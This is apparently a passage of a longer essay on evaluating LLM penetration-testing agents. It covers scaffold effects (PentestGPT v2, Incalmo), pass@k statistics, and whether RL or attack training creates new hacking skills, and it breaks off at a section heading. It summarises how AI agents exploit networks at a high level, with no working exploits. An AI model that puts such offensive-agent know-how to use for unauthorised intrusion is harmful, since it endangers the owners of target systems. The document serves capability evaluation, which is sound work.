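*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's scaffold, PentestGPT v2, in enough detail to show where its behaviour comes from. Tool wrappers check the model's request for errors, run one of 38 security tools and return tidied output. When the agent encounters an unfamiliar service, the scaffold looks up documentation and attack playbooks and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Ready-made routines combine several tool calls, and if the preferred tool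 fails, the code tries an alternative. A planner scores the difficulty of each line of attack and drops any whose score stays high after three attempts.

An observer would see an agent that handles tools fluently, recovers from failures and recognises dead ends. The model contributes to this, for example by estimating how many steps remain, but the formula and the cut-off for giving up are code. Even plain documentation can make a large difference. When Deng and colleagues gave an older system the tool instructions it lacked, without retraining the model, its completion rate on XBOW, a set of 104 web security challenges, rose from 27 to 38 per cent.

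Penligent lists similar components in its July 2025 post. It names "captcha solving", memory limits and "attack stage chaining" as the major challenges in building its demonstration, and credits four things with overcoming them:

- retrieval, which looks up stored material and adds it to the prompt;
- state machines, which fix a set of stages and the rules for moving between them;
- graph-based planning aligned with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques;
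- "command atomicity and success prediction", which the post doesn't explain.

This list is hard to reconcile with the statement just before it that the system's behaviours were not scripted, because a state machine scripts at least the order of the stages. If the instructions for one stage include checking whether a login page enforces its CAPTCHA, and retrieval supplies notes on how such checks fail, most competent models would find the missing check.

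A scripted workflow can still leave some choices to the model. The state machine might require only that the agent explore a site before attacking it, leaving the model to decide which pages to examine and what counts as a weakness. In that case, the model itself would have noticed the unenforced CAPTCHA. Both of Penligent's statements could then be true, but Penligent doesn't say in the post which component did what.

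Detailed logs would help separate the model's skill from the scaffold's contribution. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) released a 630-line scaffold for penetration-testing research that labels every call to the model with the part of the scaffold that made it, so a reader can see whether a step began in the planner or in the component that carries out its tasks. But logs can't show whether the model would have managed without a particular component. Finding that out requires removing the component and running the test again.

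### A test with four results

The basic test runs the base model and the trained model on the same tasks, with each model in both a minimal scaffold and the full one. The minimal scaffold passes the model's commands to a command line and returns the output, with no planner, retrieved notes or tool wrappers. The success rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
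|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Trained model | 12% | 40% | 28 points |
| Gain from training | 7 points | 15 points | |

The vendor's finished product scores 35 points higher than the bare base model. The scaffold alone adds 20 points, training alone adds 7, and the remaining 8 appear only when the two are combined. If the vendor reported only the total, readers might credit all of it to training. For a customer, training adds 15 points, because the product would lose that much if the vendor put the base model back. For someone who wants to know what the model can do without the vendor's software, the relevant gain is 7 points.

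The 8 points may mean that the model learned to use this particular scaffold, which is plausible if it trained inside it, but they also depend on the choice of scale. Training multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 2.6 in the minimal scaffold and 2 in the full one. On that scale, combining training with the full scaffold does slightly worse than their separate effects would predict. A vendor that claims synergy between its model and its scaffold should say which scale it used.

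The number of runs also affects which effects can be distinguished from chance. With 100 independent runs for each of the four results, the 20-point scaffold effect would be too large to attribute plausibly to chance. The standard error would be about 4 points for the 7-point training effect and nearly 8 points for the 8-point combined effect. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the combined effect would require roughly 700 runs for each result.

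Both scaffolds need the same installed tools, time limits and number of attempts, or the test will measure those differences instead. The minimal scaffold should also keep the message format the model learned in training, because a model can fail in an unfamiliar format for reasons unrelated to hacking.

A model can also get the same total score in two scaffolds while succeeding at different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but a vendor should still publish results for each task as well as the average.

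Published work on attack training rarely includes all four results. The picoCTF test of Pen-Strategist, for example, compared the base and trained models inside one existing scaffold, which gives only the full-scaffold half of the table. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on models trained for cyberattack tasks, compares its own models with other open models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For closed models, it uses the scores their developers reported, so those comparisons may reflect differences between scaffolds as well as between models.

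Larger tests are feasible. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which did not study attack training, paired three models with four scaffolds on six benchmarks and scheduled four runs of every task, for a total of 35,472 attempts.

### Incalmo: exploits in the software, plans in the model

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) provides striking evidence of a scaffold's effect on attacks. Incalmo is a layer of software between the model and the network. The model outputs high-level tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out, and ordinary code translates them into actions. If the task is to move to another machine, the code looks for a known weakness there, selects a matching exploit from a library and runs it, so the model needs no information about the weakness.

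Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, without active defenders, and gave each system five trials of 75 minutes on each network. A system succeeded on a network if it captured at least one critical asset in any trial. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 with a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. It succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks with Incalmo and on none with the command line.

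Further tests on ten of the networks show how much the results depended on the software. Each of ten models succeeded on six to nine networks using Incalmo. When the researchers replaced the high-level tasks with 19 low-level ones, no model succeeded on any network. In another test, on three networks, they kept the high-level tasks but had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry them out instead of the coded routines. When it replaced every routine, the system failed on all three networks.

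The model still made decisions rather than following a fixed sequence. In a simulation of the 2017 Equifax data breach, Sonnet 4 entered one web server, found no way forward from it and tried another. There it found login details and chose to use them on the databases. Incalmo did help with planning, through one service that kept a record of the network and another that suggested attack paths. Without access to these services, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. The same researchers also ran Caldera, an automated attack tool with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, and it largely failed. Caldera's actions differ from Incalmo's, so this doesn't show how Incalmo would perform without a model, but it suggests that a large library of actions is not enough.

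The result may not carry over to other networks. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledged that some of Incalmo's tooling "was built specifically with these research scenarios in mind".

Later models can do some of the layer's work themselves. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the toolkit. In Anthropic's detailed published comparison, Sonnet 3.5 with only a command line gave up on the Equifax simulation before finding the targets. Sonnet 4.5 recognised a known weakness, wrote a working exploit and extracted data in two of five trials. Without the toolkit, it still made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested. So the software broke into the Equifax web server in one system and the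 model did in the other, but an observer who saw only the outcome couldn't have told the two apart.

### Gains that need no attack training from an expert

Simpler scaffolds than Incalmo can also change the results. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far cheap changes could improve an agent built on an open 32-billion-parameter model. Of the five kinds of change tested, only one retrained the model, and none used outside help. Within a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing under $36, the best change raised the success rate on 36 CTF challenges by more than 40 per cent from a starting rate of 0.58.

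Part of that gain came from extra attempts. The 0.58 is the success rate on a single attempt, whereas the largest gains came in settings where the agent could try again. If every challenge had the same 58 per cent chance of success, a second attempt would raise the rate to 82 per cent, a relative gain of 42 per cent. Real challenges differ in difficulty, so a second attempt adds less than that. But Wei and colleagues found that revising the prompt between attempts worked better than retrying with the same prompt, so retries don't explain the whole gain. A vendor that reports a similar gain from attack training should show what the base model achieves with the same retries and comparable effort on its prompts.

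A scaffold can also carry skill from one model to another, so a score achieved with a scaffold can badly overstate the tested model's own skill. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, and tested it on questions about what other people know and believe. The best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, raised the small model's score from 0.488 to 0.912. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a scaffold.

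Even the description of the target can account for part of a model's apparent skill. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular built ten practice websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them in Irregular's own scaffold. The agents solved nine of the ten challenges when the instructions named one website. They solved fewer when given only the domain that hosted all the sites, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Wiz Research and Irregular don't say how many fewer, but they explain that the agents jumped between sites instead of pursuing promising leads. Much of the agents' efficiency in the directed test therefore came from a person telling them where to look.

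The agents also tended to write their own scripts where a human tester would have used standard specialist software. Wiz Research and Irregular concluded that such software "requires specific prompting". A prompt that names the right tool at the right stage would produce much of the nmap and Metasploit use that Penligent attributes to training.

Information from the scaffold can also make an agent perform worse. During a real investigation, the two companies gave an agent three directories that an earlier scan had found. The agent spent about an hour and 500 tool calls on them without success. A human investigator who started over with a broader search found the cause in about five minutes.

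### Whether scaffolds still matter in 2026

Many researchers expect better models to need less software around them. Happe and Cito report that simpler scaffolds with stronger models have gradually replaced the complex early ones. With Happe and Cito's own small scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each took over all three domains of a practice Windows network in three of five runs. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), an earlier review by the same two researchers, reports that early models depended much more on help. In one experiment with an early model, adding a planning hierarchy improved results sixfold, and background notes doubled them. By 2025, models had enough built-in knowledge to attack a practice company network without retrieved notes.

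Deng and colleagues tested the idea more directly by running five existing scaffolds with several models. On XBOW, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 12 percentage points with GPT-4o and 9 with GPT-5. They argue that most of these designs compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have, such as short memory. But the gap did not keep shrinking in their later tests of four of the scaffolds with extended reasoning, where it was 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 with GPT-5.2. Their new scaffold, PentestGPT v2, reached 91 per cent with Opus 4.5, compared with 60 for the best of the older four. Adding its tool layer alone had raised completion from 54 to 68 per cent. The researchers were testing their own design, so the margin deserves some caution, but it is too large to fit the view that scaffolds no longer matter.

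A smaller gap between scaffolds may also just mean that the tasks have become easy. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, chose a mid-level model for this reason, expecting a frontier model to solve the easier challenges in any scaffold. Their model solved 7 to 15 of 33 Cybench challenges, depending on which of five scaffolds it used. They ran each scaffold once per challenge, and Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.07 for 15 against 7, so the evidence for a difference is borderline. The lowest-scoring scaffold also had strict limits on cost and number of turns, which may explain part of the gap.

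Results outside security are mixed on how much the scaffold matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found large differences between scaffolds on software repair tasks with an older Claude model, but almost none between a minimal and a rich scaffold with Opus 4.5. But on a harder set of repair tasks, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a gap of nearly ten points between scaffolds for the same model. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tested agents on scientific work and found that the stronger model was more sensitive to its scaffold than the weaker one, and did best in the simplest scaffold. *RIFT* (2026) tested some of the newest models on rebuilding simulated worlds, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher in a rival company's scaffold than in OpenAI's.

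| Task | Model | Lowest and highest score by scaffold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web security challenges | GPT-4o | 27% and 39% | Deng and colleagues |
| Web security challenges | GPT-5 | 40% and 49% | Deng and colleagues |
| Web security challenges | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% and 91% | Deng and colleagues |
| Software repair | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% and 53.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
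| Software repair | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% and 77.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Harder software repair | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% and 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Scientific work | MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.1% and 58.1% | *Act As a Real Researcher* |
| Scientific work | Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% and 68.3% | *Act As a Real Researcher* |
| Rebuilding simulated worlds | GPT-6 Astra | 39.7 and 43.8 points | *RIFT* |

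The studies used different sets of scaffolds, so the rows don't form a trend. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested for a trend more formally, using five models and three scaffolds on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The results did not support the advance prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. For one model, the choice of scaffold changed the score by 28 points.

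Scaffolds that only make up for the weaknesses of older models seem to have lost much of their value. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that extra hand-designed structure often lowered the scores of strong agents on machine-learning tasks. It hypothesises that developers now train general models so heavily on agent work that the models can do what scaffolds used to do for them. If so, a vendor that starts from a recent general model may have a base model that already performs well in a minimal scaffold, which leaves less for the vendor's software or attack training to add.

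## Comparing the trained model with the model it started from

Suppose a vendor runs the base model and its attack-trained model in the same scaffold, and the share of challenges solved on a single attempt rises from 30 per cent to 60 per cent. The rise must come from training, but two very different changes could produce it. The base model might have solved 30 of 100 challenges every time and the rest never, and training might have added another 30. Or the base model might have solved each of the 100 challenges in about three attempts out of ten, and the trained model in about six. In that case training didn't enable the model to solve any new challenges, because the base model could have been expected to solve 97 of them if given ten attempts at each.

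A single-attempt score can't separate these cases, because it averages success rates across all the challenges. To separate them, evaluators need to run both models many times on each challenge and record which challenges each model solved at least once.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds, but the result then depends heavily on luck. The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for judging generated code, starts from a larger number of attempts, n. If c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success:

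pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. If an agent succeeds in 2 of 64 attempts at a task, its estimated pass@8 on that task is 23.6 per cent. If we instead treat 2/64 as the true success rate, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 22.4 per cent, but this method underestimates pass@8 on average.

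The estimator loses its advantage when k equals n, because it then returns 1 for any task with at least one success and 0 for the rest. One lucky success in 64 attempts therefore counts as much as 64 successes. Claims about new skills depend on the scores at this end of the curve, where k is largest.

In mathematics, pass@k is mainly a diagnostic, since a person with 64 different answers still has to find the right one. An agent that captures a flag can check that it has succeeded, so an attacker with a private copy of the target can discard the failed attempts. Pass@k at large k is therefore a fair description of what that attacker can do. On a live network, each failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the realistic k is much smaller.

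### The case that RL mostly adds reliability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models over many attempts per problem (large k) to argue that RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They studied RL with automatically checkable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and in one experiment followed a seven-billion-parameter model through training on competition mathematics. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models generally caught up and then overtook them.

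| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even on the problems it trained on, the model quadrupled its single-attempt score while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly. Similarly, on a 30-problem mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved only 19 of the same 23. The paper also reports exceptions. On an easier set of 500 mathematics problems, models trained with six different RL algorithms all scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, though at 96 to 97 per cent there was hardly any room to differ.

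Yue and colleagues explain their result by how RL training works. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts, and almost all of those it would rarely write are nonsense, so its attempts during training stay close to what it already tends to write. RL can only reward what the model tries. Demonstrations don't have this limit. A model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning stayed above its base model at every k. Others have found the same limit on RL. In *What Broke & Why*, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts. The RL-trained model solved 19, none of which were among the ten the base model had failed, so the team cancelled a longer training run. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that RL had changed their final output without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

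One reply is that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and lucky guesses add up across 256 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which RL looks better once the measure takes the reasoning into account. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by hand. Among the hardest school-level problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. The objection matters even less for CTF challenges, because a model cannot realistically guess a long random flag.

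Another reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. The usual example is ProRL, a recipe that trains for many more steps on more varied tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others. *What Broke & Why* also leaves this possibility open, because its team didn't try such a recipe.

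Averages can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that, during training, some problems the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solved and increasingly offset the gain. When the researchers restricted training to the problems with the lowest success rates, pass@256 rose above the base model's. The model may therefore have solved some new problems even if the curve is flat, although a few problems would also switch between solved and unsolved by chance if the same model took the test twice.

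*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the effect of RL depends on the base model. RL makes the model better at choosing among known solutions on tasks where it already succeeds, but may produce something new on tasks that are slightly too hard for it. This is plausible, but it leaves open how to recognise such slightly harder tasks.

### How better steps can produce a new whole

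Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give an account in which both sides are partly right. Suppose a task has M steps, the model must get every one right, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances at another. The probability of solving the whole task is then the product of the probabilities for the steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M

If a task has five steps and the model succeeds at each with probability 0.3, P is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, P becomes 0.7⁵, or about 16.8 per cent. The model then completes the whole task about 69 times as often, although each step is only a little more than twice as reliable and the model learned no step that it couldn't already perform.

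Wang and colleagues tested this with invented algebra that could not have appeared in the models' original training data. One system hid ordinary addition behind a cipher, and another used the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems that chained two to five. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 per cent became solvable after training, meaning that at least one attempt in eight succeeded. The average success rate on those problems was 60 per cent. The training had neither demonstrated nor rewarded chains of operations, so the models learned to combine them without being taught to, and this ability was new at least within the 128 attempts given to the base model.

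Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, because the reward depends on the average and a model can raise the average while getting worse at particular problems. This is one reason to publish the tasks on which a model got worse as well as those on which it improved.

Wang and colleagues' account undermines a neat distinction between a skill that training made more reliable and one that it newly combined from simpler parts. In the five-step example, the same training made the steps more reliable and produced a new combination, the completed task. Whether to call the result new depends on how often the base model completes the whole sequence and how long the tester will wait for it.

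An agent carrying out an attack can also often see that a step has failed and try again, which this algebra leaves out. If it gets three tries at each of the five steps, and each try succeeds with probability 0.3, its chance of passing each step is about 0.66 and its chance of completing the attack is about 12 per cent. Allowing enough commands per attempt for these retries would therefore raise the base model's success rate from 0.24 to about 12 per cent without any training.

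### New at which budget

The base model in the five-step example would look incapable to one tester and capable to another. The table gives each model's chance of completing the task at least once.

| Attempts | Base model (0.24% per attempt) | Trained model (16.8% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 17% |
| 8 | 2% | 77% |
| 64 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 91% | over 99.9% |

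A tester who stopped at 64 attempts would most likely report that the base model couldn't do the task and that training had created the skill. After 1,000 attempts, the same tester would most likely report that the base model already had it. Allowing unlimited attempts wouldn't resolve the question either. Unless the sampling settings rule out unlikely words, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so it would eventually write any solution.

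The rule of three gives an upper limit on a model's success rate when every attempt has failed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3/n. That is 4.7 per cent after 64 failures, 2.3 per cent after 128 and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. A tester would need more than 1,200 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 0.24 per cent. Wang and colleagues used 3/128 as their threshold for calling a task beyond the base model, which is reasonable for their purpose. But a model that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts is still dangerous if it can make many attempts.

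A vendor's statement that the base model "could not" do something is incomplete without the number of attempts and the number of commands or tool calls allowed in each.

### Varying the number of rounds as well

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both k and T in their measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. They made 64 attempts for each value of T and applied the usual estimator. Yue and colleagues had studied models that answer in a single response, and had suggested that interaction with an environment might let RL teach something new.

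The tasks were questions, with no attacks among them. There were three types, with 100 test problems each:

- mathematics problems without any tool, which served as a control because neither form of training included them;
- comparison questions, which need two searches that the agent can plan from the start;
- sequential questions, such as the nationality of the director of a certain film, where the agent must find the director before it can search for the nationality.

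The agent's only tool searched ten paragraphs supplied with each question. The researchers trained two versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Both versions used the same 200 problems, half comparison and half sequential. The imitation version learned from one expert record per problem, which the researchers assembled from the dataset's annotations. The reinforcement learning version received a reward for an exactly correct answer.

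On sequential questions with five rounds, the base model scored slightly higher than the RL version on a single attempt, at 36.3 per cent against 33.5. The RL version overtook it at about four attempts, and at 64 it had solved 81 of the 100 problems, compared with 77 for the base model and 73 for the imitation version. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with RL's lead shrinking as attempts increase. Zhai and colleagues concluded that RL "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary" on tasks that need sequential searching, and that imitation shrinks it.

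The limit on the number of rounds changed which model scored higher in some comparisons, so a vendor could make training look better or worse by choosing the limit. On comparison questions with five rounds, the RL version beat the base model on a single attempt by 27.8 per cent to 18.6. With two rounds, the base model led by 31.6 per cent to 29.9. The base model did worse when it could keep searching, so much of RL's apparent gain at five rounds came from fixing a problem that a shorter limit would have avoided.

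### Testing five gains against one loss

The RL version's four-problem lead on sequential questions came from five problems that only it solved and one that only the base model solved. An exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if training had made no difference. The test ignores problems that both models solved or both failed, and assumes that each of the other six was equally likely to favour either model. Of the 64 possible outcomes, seven favour the RL version on at least five problems and seven favour the base model on at least five, so the probability is 14/64, or about 0.22.

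The gap between the RL and imitation versions was wider. Of the ten sequential questions that only one of them solved, the RL version solved nine and the imitation version solved one. The same calculation gives 22/1,024, or about 0.02.

| Comparison | Task type | Gained | Lost | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL against base | Mathematics, untrained | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| RL against base | Comparison questions | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
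| RL against base | Sequential questions | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Imitation against base | Mathematics, untrained | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Imitation against base | Comparison questions | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Imitation against base | Sequential questions | 3 | 7 | 0.34 |
| RL against imitation | Sequential questions | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |

The mathematics problems, which served as the control category, suggest how much change to expect from chance. After RL on search questions, three of them became solvable and three stopped being solvable. After imitation training on search records, which contained no mathematics, five became solvable and none were lost. This gain is cleaner than the one behind the paper's main claim, yet copying search records is not a plausible way to learn mathematics.

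The experiment therefore doesn't establish that RL expanded what the model could do. It doesn't support the narrower claim about sequential questions either, because comparison questions showed the same gains and losses. The strongest evidence for the paper comes from pooling the two trained categories, which gives ten gains against two losses and a p-value of about 0.04, but pooling them is a choice made after seeing the results. The pooled result also depends on when training stopped. At a checkpoint 150 steps earlier, the RL version had solved 78 sequential questions and 83 comparison questions, one more than the base model in each category, while the final version solved four more in each.

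Zhai and colleagues checked for sampling error by simulating new attempts from each problem's observed success rate. If the base model failed a problem in all 64 attempts, the simulated model can never solve it, although by the rule of three the true success rate could be over 4 per cent. Even with this flaw, the 95 per cent intervals for problems gained (two to eight) and problems lost (one to five) overlap.

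The evidence that RL did better than imitation is stronger, though correcting for the three possible pairwise comparisons on sequential questions would put the p-value of 0.02 just above the usual threshold. The cause is also less clear than the paper suggests. Both versions used the same 200 problems, but the imitation version learned from one formulaic record for each, while the RL version learned from 16,000 attempts of its own. In 64 attempts at a sequential question, the imitation version produced about 15 different series of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL version. More varied demonstrations might have made imitation work as well as RL.

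Zhai and colleagues describe RL as shifting probability towards strategies the base model already had. In the five gained problems, the base model usually found the first paragraph but failed to use it to build the right second search, the sort of weak step that Wang and colleagues' derivation describes. The gain was modest. With three rounds allowed, the RL version solved about 74 sequential questions in 32 attempts and the base model solved 76 in 64, so training helped less than doubling the base model's attempts.

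Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, report larger gains on four kinds of interactive task, including programming and database queries. Their RL-trained models continued to outperform the base models as the number of attempts grew. With eight attempts and all the allowed turns, training raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 33.5 to 46.0 per cent on database queries and from 48.3 to 59.0 per cent on programming. With a quarter of the turns, both versions scored 23.1 per cent on database queries, and on programming the trained version scored 29.2 per cent, below the base model's 34.0.

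To find out what had improved, Zhu and colleagues put the trained and base models in identical situations partway through a task. In programming, the trained model made the better next move in only 46.8 per cent of situations. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, that rose to 67.3 per cent, and the trained model went on to solve 38.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 22.9 per cent for the base model. RL had mainly taught the model to recover from errors, which helps only if it has turns left. Recovery would be valuable in an attack, where first tries often fail. But eight failed attempts are too few to show that a task was beyond the base model, since a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will fail all eight about one time in ten.

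### The comparison that attack training still lacks

No published experiment appears to compare a model before and after attack training over tens or hundreds of attempts per challenge. Kong and colleagues allowed three attempts per task for Pentest-R1, and Muzsai and colleagues allowed eight for Random-Crypto. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) and *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained agents to imitate records of CTF attempts, and both give single-attempt scores in their main tables.

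The closest published data come from Ginige and colleagues, whose picoCTF test gave each model five runs at each of 20 challenges. The base model solved five challenges at least once, and the RL-trained model solved those five and six more. Six gains and no losses give a sign-test p-value of about 0.03, which is reasonable evidence that training helped but very weak evidence of new skill, because five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 45 per cent. On the six gained challenges, the trained model itself succeeded in only 7 of 30 runs. If the base model's true success rate on each of them was 5 per cent, it had about a one-in-five chance of failing all 30 of its runs, and it would have a 96 per cent chance of solving any given one of them at least once in 64 attempts. The model also only advised on strategy, and the scaffold relied on a person to carry out the commands.

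A proper test would run at least three models in the same scaffold: the base model, a version trained only on the demonstrations, and the fully trained model. The base model's prompt should explain the required format and include an example unrelated to the challenges, so that the model doesn't fail just because its commands are badly formed. Each attempt should start in a fresh copy of the environment, with no memory of earlier attempts. The whole test should be repeated with low, medium and high limits on the number of commands.

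The number of challenges matters as much as the number of attempts. If gains truly outnumber losses by five to one, about 17 challenges would have to change outcome between the two models for the sign test to have a roughly 86 per cent chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. Zhai and colleagues saw six changes per 100 problems, and at that rate it would take nearly 300 challenges to get 17 changes. The CTF-Dojo experiment used 323 challenges from three existing benchmarks, so a set of that size is available, but the models may have memorised solutions to published challenges.

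Every model would make 64 attempts at every challenge. The base model and the fully trained model would then each make 1,000 fresh attempts at every challenge that only one of them had solved, because the first round picks out lucky results along with real differences. With 300 challenges and 18 such differences, the second round would need 36,000 attempts, slightly fewer than the 38,400 these two models made in the first. This is a lot of computing but not an unreasonable amount. The *Cyber-Zero* scaffold gets through more than 300 challenges in under five hours, so 64 passes would take one model about two weeks on similar hardware. Training should also be repeated from different random starting points, since a gain from a single run could be due to luck rather than the training method.

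If the base model solves a disputed challenge a few times in 1,000 attempts, training made an existing skill more reliable, and the vendor can report by how much. If the base model fails all 1,000 attempts and the trained model succeeds often, the skill is new at that budget, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the base model's success rate. The tester can then save copies of the environment after each stage of a successful attack and start the base model from each one. If it can complete every stage separately, the tester can multiply its success rates for the stages and compare the product with its success rate on the whole attack. If the two are close, training strengthened the steps of a sequence that the base model could already assemble. If the rate on the whole attack is far lower, the base model lacked the ability to connect the stages.

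## Changing the environment while keeping the task the same

A trained model can beat its base model throughout a test without having learned much that applies elsewhere. If the test exercises resemble the training exercises, the gain may depend on details that another target won't share, such as a password, a file path or a network address. Evaluators can check for this by changing those details while keeping the task the same, then measuring how much of the gain remains.

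### What "unseen" can mean

Developers often call their test challenges "unseen", a word that covers several quite different tests. The smallest change is to put new values into a known exercise. For example, a model trained on Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter by a fixed number of places, could be given one with a different shift. A bigger change is a new exercise of a known kind, such as a letter-substitution puzzle by another author. The tester can also use a kind of weakness left out of training, or give the agent an unfamiliar tool.

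| What is new | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The values in a known exercise | The model is not repeating a stored answer. | It may be following a fixed recipe for this exercise. |
| The exercise, but not the kind of weakness | The recipe works outside one author's or generator's exercises. | The demonstrations or rewards may have taught the technique directly. |
| The kind of weakness | The model can do something that this training did not cover. | The base model may already have been able to do it. |
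| The tool | The agent can learn to use a tool from its documentation and output. | The tool may work much like a familiar one. |

Random-Crypto's main test belongs in the first row. Muzsai and colleagues generated the test challenges from the same 50 types of encryption as the training challenges, with new keys, flags and background stories. The model had probably met most Caesar cipher keys before, though, because the cipher has only 25 possible shifts and training used about 1,000 challenges from the easy types alone. The test shows that the model didn't just memorise flags, but it can't show that the model could break a type of cipher it hadn't practised. The picoCTF test was more demanding, because other people wrote those challenges and many had nothing to do with encryption. The gains there were much smaller.

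Two of the other training experiments went further and withheld whole kinds of weakness from training. Normann and colleagues' model still failed most of its runs on the withheld family. In Bradway and colleagues' experiment, GRPO alone more than doubled the number of tasks solved with withheld techniques, which is the best evidence of transfer from attack training in any of these experiments. But the techniques were withheld only from the GRPO training, and the base model already solved some of the tasks.

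A model's tools may already include an attack for a weakness that is new to the model. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke into a server through a vulnerability that became public about three months after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model identified the service, searched Metasploit for the service's name and found a ready-made attack. It used the tool library competently, but whoever wrote the attack had already solved the hard part. A tester who wants to know whether a model can handle a new weakness should first check that its tools don't already include an attack for it.

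### One company network with six sets of addresses

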